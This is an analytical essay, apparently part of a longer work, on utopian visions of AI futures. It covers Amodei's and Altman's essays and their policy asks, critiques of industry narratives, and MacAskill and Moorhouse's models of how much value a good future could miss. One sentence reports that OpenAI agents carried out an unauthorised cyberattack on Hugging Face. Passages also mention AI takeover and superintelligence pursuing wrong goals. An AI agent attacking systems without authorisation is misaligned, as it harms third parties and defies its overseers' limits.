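Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, thinks a good future should disturb people today in at least some ways. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. According to LessWrong's summary of the essay, he would react this way because the world had gone right.

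The essay belongs to a series on what Yudkowsky calls *fun theory*, which asks how much fun is possible and whether people could ever run out of it. He wrote it partly because people may lose the motivation to create a future if every picture of it looks like a terrible place to live. He wants to keep the right kinds of difficulty in a good life, much as a game needs challenges to be worth playing. This answers the complaint about dullness, as Karnofsky's second world does. Karnofsky reassures his readers by staying close to the present, but Yudkowsky warns that a reassuring utopia is probably too timid.

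Fear is weak evidence against an imagined society, but it is no evidence in its favour either. Suppose that 80% of better futures would frighten people today, and 95% of worse ones. Someone who thought a future equally likely to be better or worse, and then found it frightening, should raise her probability that it is worse only from 50% to about 54%. An ancient Roman would have been horrified by much of early medieval Europe, often with good reason. To learn more, readers have to ask what frightens them. Franklin might be shocked both by women in government and by the power of modern weapons, but only the first would be a sign of progress.

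### Starting from the best moments

Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008) hardly describes a society. An inhabitant of the future writes to a present-day human and asks her to remember the best moments of her life, when everything seemed more vivid than usual. Such moments fade quickly and become hard to recall. The letter writer tells her, "you hold the fading proof in your hands" that a higher kind of life is possible.

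Ord makes a similar argument in *The Precipice*, in a passage that Gillis quotes. He writes that people have already seen enough to know that life can be much grander than it usually is, and that humanity might one day learn to make such experiences last longer. Doing so could require changes to human psychology, which he thinks people should approach with caution.

Unlike Karnofsky's account, this argument gives a doubter some reason for confidence. Someone who remembers an afternoon far better than an ordinary one has evidence that life can be better than it usually is, and she can accept that evidence without liking anybody's plan for a society.

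Orwell's point about contrast is a serious objection, since an afternoon may have been wonderful partly because the week before it was grim. The joy may also have been a response to an event, such as the birth of a child, and anyone who would refuse the experience machine may not want the joy without the child. Bostrom's argument is therefore stronger for a future with more such events, and a greater capacity to enjoy them, than for one that only prolongs the feeling.

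It is harder to judge how far a good life could go beyond present experience. Bostrom once imagined great apes debating whether to evolve into humans, with unlimited bananas as the main argument in favour. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but the apes would not have foreseen music, friendship by letter or mathematics. The comparison is a good reason not to treat today's best moments as the limit, but people might not care about whatever lies beyond them, just as a room that becomes more pleasant as it warms from 10 to 20 degrees does not keep improving up to 60. Karnofsky counts Bostrom's letter among the abstract utopias, and a reader who has never had one of these best moments, or cannot remember one, may find nothing in it to picture.

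## Utopia and catastrophe in public argument about AI

The writer of Bostrom's letter only wants a reader to believe that life could be much better. The heads of AI companies want this too, but they also want laws, investment and public patience, and they describe good futures partly to get them. Some of their opponents describe catastrophes for similar reasons. To get from an imagined future to a policy, a writer needs four claims:

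1. This future is possible.
2. It would be good (or, in a warning, terrible).
3. It is likely, at least under certain conditions.
4. A particular policy would help to bring it about (or prevent it).

A reader who loves the picture can easily accept the policy without noticing that nobody has argued for it.

### What the writers describe and what they want

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI". By this he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If everything goes right, biology makes 50 to 100 years of progress in that time. Doctors can prevent or cure most cancer and most mental illness, and people may live to 150. Amodei wants readers to have something to hope for and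 to support an "entente", a coalition of democracies that scales up AI quickly, keeps advanced chips from its adversaries, and shares the benefits with countries that back it.

Amodei's 2026 essays are more about danger, and his demands grew within months. In January, he warned in "The Adolescence of Technology" that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Quartz), and he wanted transparency laws as a first step, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on the industry to slow down.

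Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is more reassuring in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He writes that humanity is already "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, while people still love their families and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he expects people to adapt as they did after the industrial revolution. He proposes solving alignment first, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want in the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

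Altman asks readers to accept a lot with little argument. He mentions good governance only in brackets and does not explain what should happen if nobody solves alignment. People adapted to the industrial revolution while employers and governments still needed them, but they could not rely on being needed under gradual disempowerment. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it will not be.

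In a blog post three months later, Altman (2025) argued from a possible future to a policy in a few sentences. With ten gigawatts of computing power, he wrote, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on Earth. Nobody wants to choose between the two, he said, "so let's go build". He gave no reason to think that ten gigawatts would be enough for either. He also hoped for a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At that rate, producing another ten gigawatts for the second project would take only ten weeks.

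The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. Its staff make five claims in *The Problem* (2025): AI will not stop at human level, superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, these will very likely be the wrong goals, such systems would be lethally dangerous, and a sufficiently aggressive policy can still avert the disaster. They propose an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence.

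MIRI does not have to persuade anyone that extinction would be terrible, so the dispute is about how likely it is and what would prevent it. Someone who thinks the danger is real but unlikely may still want the off switch, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But she would have to consider what people would give up for it, including the cures Amodei describes.

### Testing Amodei's essay claim by claim

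Amodei argues most carefully that his future is possible. He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which come about once a year, drive perhaps more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Scientists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei concludes that many brilliant virtual biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, though not a hundred times, because experiments on cells, animals and people take time.

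This is plausible, although the same names might also recur because famous laboratories attract the best students and the most money. Some of his figures are less convincing. He thinks cancer deaths could be reduced by 95% or more, and points out that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, 50 to 100 years of progress would reduce them by 64–87%, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. AI would have to do more than speed up the present trend. It might, for example by finding drugs that destroy cancers before they grow, but the trend supports only the weaker claim that most cancer deaths would disappear.

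His "dream scenario" for poor countries has a similar gap. He hopes that 20% annual economic growth would raise sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's present level, roughly $13,000, in five to ten years. Without population growth, the region would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. With population growth of about 2.5% a year, it would reach only about $9,700 after ten years, though that is still almost five times its starting level.

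Hardly anyone would object to the cures in Amodei's imagined future. He thinks that common intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy lead to democracy and the rule of law, so many attempts to imagine a good world end up in roughly the same place. But he admits that his vision contains political choices not everyone will agree with. The most controversial is probably an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand over their rivals. A reader outside the coalition of democracies might want the cancer drugs without wanting this dominance, and the benefits of the drugs are no reason for her to accept it.

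Amodei does not say how likely the future he describes is as a whole, and near the end he writes that he doesn't know if it is realistic. But he writes that AI's basic development and many of its benefits seem inevitable unless the risks "derail everything". He is most confident about biology and less confident about poverty, and he sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour peace or democracy. A reader who forms one general impression may apply Amodei's confidence about medicine to his hopes for politics.

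The policy needs a separate argument, because the reasoning about biology does not depend on which countries have the best chips. Amodei argues that authoritarian governments with powerful AI would be too terrible to contemplate, so democracies must be able to set the terms. But he set aside the risks of AI in this essay, so he did not weigh this danger against the danger that a hurried coalition would build an AI system it could not control.

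In September 2026 Amodei promised much the same benefits, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, but he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two reasons. AI was becoming better at developing AI, and OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also wanted democracies to seek cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible. Nearly the same good future accompanied a call to scale up quickly in 2024 and a call to slow down in 2026, so which policy it supports depends on beliefs about the risks and the rivals.

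In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risks depend on what people choose to do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, because even if people's choices can raise or lower the risk, there may be no choice that makes AI safe.

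### What two discourse studies found

Two 2025 studies looked for patterns in this kind of writing. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven executives and investors. He labelled sentences that expressed excessive trust in technology, sentences that contradicted it, and responses to worries about AI. He counted the labels per 1,000 words, gave the most important ones double weight, and subtracted the critical total from the favourable one. The scores helped him choose passages to read closely.

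Ten of the 14 texts combine a utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Pérez-Urbina argues that this combination makes rapid development look both unavoidable and desirable. In one passage from Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (2024), AI's abilities bring "shared prosperity", and Pérez-Urbina notes that "we" appear only as passive beneficiaries. In 13 texts, the author acknowledges a risk and then manages, justifies or resolves it in a way that favours technology. The other text, the investor Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", acknowledges no risks.

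Pérez-Urbina judges *Machines of Loving Grace* more kindly. He calls it "benign techno-optimism", a kind of writing whose authors are hopeful but deny that technology guarantees progress, and also propose non-technological remedies. He adds that such writing could still help the industry keep control of its own oversight.

A serious weakness of his scoring is that rebutting a worry raises a text's score whether or not the rebuttal is correct. An executive who accurately explained that a chatbot query uses very little water would therefore seem more devoted to the doctrine. The finding about the ten texts is also less striking than it sounds, because one sentence can earn both labels, as in Pérez-Urbina's own example, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind."

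*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on AI's present harms. It examines what future each describes, who wins and loses, what role technology plays, and how much people can still change.

MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR disagree sharply about who benefits. MIRI argues that whoever controls a superintelligence may briefly gain power, but that everyone loses if the superintelligence has the wrong goals. Andreessen treats entrepreneurs as heroes and trusts markets to benefit everyone else. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities and wants those communities to be free to refuse it.

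Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all three, because each group presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. This use of the word is too broad. An engineer who warns that a bridge will collapse unless somebody repairs it is not a fatalist, and MIRI's staff would have no reason to campaign for an off switch if they thought doom was certain. It is more convincing to criticise each group for recognising only one remedy, because readers may then stop looking for others.

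Both studies rest on a few texts. One manifesto cannot represent everyone who fears extinction, and Pérez-Urbina had to leave out Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because neither had published a suitable text. Five of his seven authors were more favourable to technology in their later text, but he warns that a different purpose or audience may explain this. For example, Amodei's first text was a speech about Anthropic's safety policy, and his second was an essay about the benefits of AI.

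Neither study measured what readers came to believe. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning people to read an essay with or without its utopian passages, then asking them about the policy.

### The charge that utopia serves as an excuse

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, criticises the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any intellectual task. It traces this pursuit to a family of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, which it connects to twentieth-century eugenics. It argues that AI developers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability, while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. The science writer Adam Becker makes a similar charge against technology billionaires in *More Everything Forever* (2025).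 He thinks their visions of superintelligence and space settlement are implausible but profitable, and that these visions let the billionaires treat today's problems as unimportant.

If 10^16 people might live in the future, raising the probability that they will exist by one in a million would be worth ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. Almost any present harm would then seem acceptable if it made their existence even slightly more likely. The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar fear that utopians would use their ideal to justify violence.

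Someone who uses the size of the future to justify harm today still has to show that the harm helps. Underpaying the workers who label a company's data does not make extinction less likely. The same reasoning can support caution, since even a small reduction in the risk of losing a vast future is worth much more than reaching it ten years sooner. So the size of the future does not by itself excuse a company that races ahead.

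One reply to Gebru, Torres and Becker is that critics also rely on a picture of a good society. DAIR's researchers want communities to help choose research questions, be paid for taking part, and have the right to refuse harmful systems. They too have to show that their policies would lead to the society they want. This reply is limited, because a person can recognise exploitation without having a utopia in mind. But it does show that critics can object only to particular futures or to how people use them, not to imagining good futures in general.

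Another reply is that an argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers took Amodei's call to slow down for marketing, while others thought it far too weak. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. But Karpf still agrees with him that commercial competition can make serious harm from AI more likely.

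An author's interests matter more when readers have to take the author's word for something. Anyone can check the arithmetic about cancer, but outsiders cannot easily check how well Anthropic controls its models. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators continuing access to AI companies. He compares these evaluators to bank inspectors, but Karpf objects that bank inspectors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. Amodei had asked in June for a power to block a model's release, which would partly meet this objection if a government adopted it.

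### Letting other people imagine the future

A few executives wrote most of the visions in Pérez-Urbina's collection. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute tried to involve more people through a worldbuilding contest with up to $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to describe a plausible and hopeful world in 2045. They had to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years, that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and that there had been no major war or other global catastrophe. Each entry needed a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answers to a list of questions, and a piece of art or other media.

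One of the winning entries was *Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. It describes countries and cities experimenting with new institutions, such as prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen and the prices serve as forecasts. Better institutions then help humanity manage AI. Most of the story is about good governance, which Altman only mentions.

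The timeline was a good requirement, because it forced entrants to explain how the world might get from 2022 to the future they wanted. The other rules restricted them more than a contest about hopeful futures needed to. Since AGI had to exist, nobody could submit a world that had decided not to build it, although many people might consider that the most hopeful future.

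## How much value a pleasant future could miss

A hopeful world, like those the worldbuilding contest asked for, may be far from the best one people could have. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that a future could be rich, free and peaceful, and please everyone who lived in it, but still miss most of the value humanity could have achieved.

They compare every future with a *best feasible future*, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. A future with at least 90% of its value is a *eutopia*, or near-best future, and one with at least 50% is a *mostly-great future*. Using these percentages requires knowing what half the value of a civilisation means.

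### Measuring value with gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill take their measure from decision theory. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. To value some other future, F, they compare having F for certain with a gamble that leads to a best feasible future with probability p and to extinction otherwise. If p is close to 0, F is better, and if p is close to 1, the gamble is better. The value of F is the probability at which they are equally good:

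v(F) = p, if F for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of a best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction.

A future is therefore worth less than a half only if a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction would be better. This is a lot to believe about a pleasant future, since it means that a gamble with a 50% chance of human extinction is better than a wonderful world for certain. Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, gives an even starker example in its newsletter, with only a 10% chance of the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the pleasant future intuitively seems much better here, but they conclude that this intuition is wrong.

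"Better" here refers only to how good the prospects are, so someone can think the coin toss is better and still think that nobody may stake other people's lives on it. The date of the extinction also matters. In the newsletter, it comes only after a few hundred years, so the gamble kills nobody alive today. A reader who rejects the coin toss for her children's sake can check whether she would still reject it given the later date.

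The measure combines how much good a future contains with how one feels about risk. A reader may believe that a best feasible future would contain ten times as much happiness as a pleasant one, but still prefer the pleasant one to the coin toss because the toss could lose everything. By definition, she then values the pleasant future more than half as much as the best one.

The measure also requires that any two futures be comparable. Suppose a reader cannot say whether a civilisation of contemplative monks would be better than one of brilliant, quarrelsome artists. If the two were exactly equal, giving the monks slightly better food should make their civilisation the better one, but she probably still could not say which was better. Similarly, a pleasant future may seem to her neither better nor worse than any of the gambles with a chance between 30% and 80%. Then its value is not a single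 number, and there is no answer to whether it exceeds a half. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls comparability "a very substantive assumption" in a footnote and leaves the alternative to later research.

### Four flaws that common-sense utopia could hide

The test case is *common-sense utopia*, a future in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that does not harm others, and can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances safely, people settle conflicts by bargaining instead of war, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and non-biological beings hardly suffer.

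An easygoing liberal, in Moorhouse and MacAskill's terms, thinks a pleasant future is enough. She wants people to be able to live as they like and does not much mind what they choose. The freedom-based utopia was popular in Karnofsky's survey, which suggests that many people would agree.

History gives some reason to distrust this reaction. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people today are in the middle of another moral catastrophe, partly because tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year. People with very different values also see the present as deeply flawed. Many religious believers think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith, opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions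 a year, and socialists see widespread alienation among workers.

Abundance might remove some of these flaws without changing anyone's mind. If meat grown without animals became cheaper than farmed meat, most factory farms would close. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore look for flaws that could remain even if everyone were rich and mostly got what they wanted.

**Population.** On the *total view*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a *critical-level view*, a person's wellbeing adds value only above some positive level, and any shortfall subtracts value. Suppose the same resources could support either 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 3 each. On the total view, the larger population is three times as good, at 30 trillion units against 10 trillion. With a critical level of 4, the smaller population is worth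 9.6 trillion and the larger one is worth minus 10 trillion, which is worse than if nobody existed. Whichever population a society chose, people who held one of these views would regard the choice as a catastrophe. The inhabitants might never notice, because adding more people would not make the existing ones better off.

**Digital beings.** Common-sense utopia contains little digital suffering, but its citizens might still own conscious software and switch it off when a task is done. This would be terrible if owning such a being is wrong even when it enjoys its work, or if every shutdown is a death. Society could avoid this by giving digital beings full rights, including the vote. But if a million of them doubled every year, they would outnumber the hundred billion humans within 17 years. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important could regard that as the loss of nearly everything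 worthwhile. Society could instead give digital beings legal protection without the vote, but those who believe in political equality would object.

**Wellbeing.** Hedonism, the target of Nozick's experience machine, has two main rivals. *Objective list theories* add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty to pleasure. According to *preference satisfactionism*, a person's life goes well if they get what they want. At present, the three theories mostly have similar practical implications, since health, education and money usually make people better off according to all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the theories to curves that pass through the same few points and diverge everywhere else.

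Theories of wellbeing would diverge widely once people could design minds. A society might build "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss without friends, knowledge or real autonomy. On an objective list theory, filling the future with them would waste almost all of its potential value. If hedonism is true, the libraries, love affairs and mountain walks of common-sense utopia waste resources, because the same energy could produce far more bliss. On a preference theory, an easy solution would be to create beings who want only what they already have, but a hedonist would see no value in them if they felt nothing.

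**Space.** People in common-sense utopia can live beyond the Earth, but someone has to decide who owns the rest of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first settlers may take nearly all the resources that will ever be available, perhaps permanently. If the rule is first come, first served, a tiny group could own most of the stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so equal shares would give each of today's eight billion people two and a half, but many owners would have no use for them or would use them badly. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of space alone as an eternal nature reserve, which would be the greatest waste to someone who thinks that a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock.

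These conflicts mean that no society can satisfy every moral view, but they don't by themselves show that common-sense utopia is probably bad on the correct one. A society that chose at random between two options on each of the four questions would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, but not every question matters on every view. For example, a hedonist who accepts the total view cares about ownership of digital beings only if it affects how those beings feel. The argument is strongest for someone who cares about several of these questions separately and thinks that getting one wrong can ruin a future that gets the others right.

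### Multiplying instead of adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise good future by treating the future's value as the product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In their example, the six factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, which sounds like a fairly good future, but the product is only 0.021 because one factor is 0.03.

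In the simplest model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages 0.5^5, or about 0.03. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the 75th percentile at 0.034 and the 99.9th, which they treat as the best feasible future in this model, at about 0.48.

One can also work out how many of these futures are mostly great. With L = −ln x, the probability that the product exceeds x is

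1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24).

By this arithmetic, which is not in the essay, only about 1.5% of futures reach half of 0.48. The essay itself defines a best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that.

The result depends heavily on how the factors are related. They might be correlated, because a society that thinks carefully about digital beings will probably think carefully about population too. In the extreme case, all five factors are always equal. They might also be substitutes, so that more happiness can make up for less diversity, and then an average is a better model than a product. All the figures below are arithmetic:

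| How the five factors combine | Best feasible future (99.99th percentile) | Average future, as a share of the best | Futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and multiplied | 0.64 | 5% | 0.6% |
| Always equal and multiplied | 1.00 | 17% | 13% |
| Independent and averaged | 0.92 | 55% | 62% |

If value is averaged instead of multiplied, most futures are mostly great, although only about 0.4% are near-best. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplying with an analogy to individual lives. A severely depressed person with good friends, a comfortable home and work she loves may have a level of wellbeing closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. This is convincing about depression, which spoils the enjoyment of everything else, but a person who has never cared for music can still have one of the best lives.

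The value of a future probably depends on some factors that multiply together and others that add. Consciousness plausibly multiplies the other values, since a universe without any conscious beings might be worthless however diverse its machines were. On the total view, value adds up across galaxies, so a society that put half of them to excellent use and left the rest empty would lose only about half the value.

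The result also depends on the range of the factors. Common-sense utopia is defined as happy, free and diverse, so it should not get random scores for these. If each of the five factors fell between 0.5 and 1, the average product would rise from 0.03 to about 0.24. The model therefore applies better to futures in general than to common-sense utopia, which would score very low only if it failed badly on something its description leaves open.

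*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical blog post, objects that the model's factors cannot be negative, even though humanity might spread suffering wildlife across the universe or punish wrongdoers excessively. This is a serious limitation because a larger civilisation is worse if its inhabitants are miserable, so giving humanity more power could do harm, as the post points out. Letting the factors run from −1 to 1 would not help, because two terrible failures would then multiply to give a positive value. The model can show how a good future might fall short of a better one, but comparing good futures with hellish ones requires a different model.

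### Fussy and easygoing moral views

The product model assumes a particular way of combining values, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which moral views set such a high standard. They call a view *fussy* if few futures come close to the best, and *easygoing* if many do. More precisely, a view is fussy if the probability of a mostly-great future is less than about 1%, assuming humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. It is a separate question whether people would agree on the best future or bargain their way towards it.

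On *linear* views, which roughly include the total view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. These views are clearly fussy, because they imply that a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and left the other galaxies empty would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future.

Even a civilisation that settled every galaxy might use them for the wrong thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a few uses of resources probably produce far more value than almost any others, much as a few people own a large share of all wealth. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most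 intense. The survey is weak evidence, since an experience can be intense without being valuable, and we can infer little from human memories about what a civilisation could do with a galaxy.

Linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be vastly better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people find this fanatical, which is one reason to accept a *bounded* view, on which value has a ceiling, so once a civilisation has enough happy galaxies, another adds very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are not easygoing, even though they sound it.

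The ceiling might apply to the value of the entire universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only very slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so twice the resources would still produce about twice the value, which makes this view as fussy in practice as a linear one.

Alternatively, the ceiling might apply only to the difference humanity makes. In that case, it matters how good and bad things combine. As an illustration that is not in the essay, suppose that x happy star systems are worth x/(1 + x), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and that x miserable ones are worth −x/(1 + x). A common-sense utopia around one star is then worth 0.5. Now consider a civilisation with 10^22 star systems, two of which are miserable.

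- If one values the good and the bad separately and then adds the results, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad about −0.67. The total is about 0.33, so this is not a mostly-great future.
- If one first subtracts the miserable systems from the happy ones and applies the formula to what is left, the value is almost exactly 1.

Adding separately is extremely fussy, because a future has to be almost entirely free of bad things to score well. Subtracting first is easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it lets a tiny change greatly alter a future's value. If a million happy galaxies were exactly balanced by a million miserable ones, the future would be worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would raise it to 0.5.

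This objection is strong, but adding separately faces an equally strong one. It is hard to believe that two miserable star systems could cancel two-thirds of the value of 10^22 happy ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that such views are fussy, but a reader could equally conclude that this way of adding is wrong, so their case against easygoing views is less decisive than it looks.

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's EA Forum summary of the essay, proposed a third way. It multiplies people's average wellbeing by a function of their number that rises more and more slowly. Adding a happy star system to a balanced future would then barely change its value, because it would barely change the average. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the basic idea, and agreed that it avoids the tipping problem. But he said this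 view would also have to count only the difference humanity makes, or it would be linear in practice. It would also make the value of one place depend on what exists elsewhere. And it would probably make early extinction look very good, since even a small chance of a vast miserable future could outweigh good futures whose value has a ceiling.

Someone unsure which view is right could average the values the views assign to a future. In one of the essay's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. If the three views are equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.53, which makes common-sense utopia mostly great.

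Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this simple average because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. They point out that astronomers learned around the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unbounded view, this discovery made any familiar benefit less than a billionth as large relative to the best feasible future. Under the simple average, the unbounded view would therefore have lost nearly all its influence on everyday choices, merely because there was more space. The methods they find more plausible give unbounded views more weight, but some of these methods favor safe options and others favor ambitious ones, and they do not insist on any of them. So whether common-sense utopia is worth more than a half depends partly on how to compare moral theories, which nobody has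 settled.

### Survival against flourishing

If good futures usually miss most of the possible value, preventing extinction may not be the only urgent task. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares two ways of improving the future. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or a takeover by AI. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss. As an illustration close to his own views, he supposes that surviving is 80% and flourishing is 10% of the value of a best feasible future:

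- As things stand, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- If humanity were certain to survive, it would be 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02.
- If every surviving future were as good as possible, it would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72.

The expected loss from failing to flourish is therefore 36 times the expected loss from not surviving. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating the risk of not surviving.

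In general, the ratio is S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F), where S (surviving) is the chance of survival and F (flourishing) is the average value of surviving futures as a percentage of the best. MacAskill calculates that the ratio rises to 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%, and to 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%. It falls to 1 if the easygoing liberal is right, surviving futures are on average worth 80% of the best, and the chance of survival is also 80%. The case for working on flourishing therefore depends heavily on the argument about fussy views.

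The ratio measures only the scale of the two problems, not how much anyone can do about them. If some effort could close 1% of the gap in surviving, the same effort would have to close about 0.03% of the gap in flourishing to do as much good, which might be easy or impossible. MacAskill calls this uncertainty the strongest argument against his position, so he says only that flourishing is roughly as high a priority as surviving and does not claim confidently that it is higher. He thinks people should at least find out what they could do, and suggests starting with the concentration of power, the rights of digital beings and the governance of space.

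*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* doubts that people can predict the effects of such work. A treaty about space signed today, for example, might prevent a better one that superintelligence would have helped to write. This is a good reason to make early agreements temporary, but without any agreement, whoever arrived first might take everything.

MacAskill mentions other considerations that the ratio leaves out. Most people already want to avoid catastrophe, so flourishing probably gets less attention. A world that narrowly escapes extinction is also likely to be badly coordinated, which makes its future less valuable than average. However, people have special obligations to those alive today, which generally favour preventing catastrophe.

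Critics have drawn opposite conclusions from the product model. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that MacAskill understates his case. If the product has hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10^-20 of the possible value, so flourishing would probably matter more than survival even if it were extremely hard to improve.

In the comments on the EA Forum summary, the researcher Carl Shulman argues almost the reverse. In his view, if the future's value is that fragile, people will get many factors wrong whatever they do, and the result will still be an extreme failure. He would rather focus on the possibility that wealth, better reasoning and bargaining will lead people to get things right by default. In that case, preventing something that would stop them, such as a whimsical permanent dictatorship, could save nearly all the possible value.

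The arithmetic supports Shulman on this point. Perfecting one factor doubles the expected value, however many factors there are. With five factors, the expected value rises from 0.03 to 0.06, a large gain. With 100 factors, it rises from about 8 × 10^-31 to 16 × 10^-31. That gain is negligible compared with even a small increase in the chance of a robustly good outcome.

MacAskill replied that Shulman would be right if there were 100 factors, but perhaps not if there were five. People could also focus on situations where society has already got all but one factor right, or find ways to improve all the factors together. Good public reasoning might improve them all, since it would help with digital beings, population and space.

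He accepted Shulman's argument for futures that go well because people came to recognise what is good and acted on it. But he rejected it for futures that go well only because the correct moral view is easygoing. Achieving all the possible value on a bounded view may not matter as much as achieving all of it on an unbounded one, even though both are scored as 100%. This reply is sound, but it brings back the unsolved problem of comparing moral theories.

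### When a small fraction misleads

In the essay's example, common-sense utopia is worth only 0.0001 on the unbounded view, even though everyone in it is wonderfully happy and there is no war. The number is small because a best feasible future would be so much larger or more extraordinary. Similarly, a nurse who has saved £50,000 is not destitute, even though her savings are a millionth of a £50 billion fortune.

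Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many futures far below a half would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". Common-sense utopia would also be an immense improvement for anyone who is now hungry, ill or at war, even if some other future would be ten thousand times better. A fraction is useful for comparing large projects that affect the whole future, but it is a bad guide to how much gratitude or regret people should feel about the world they get.

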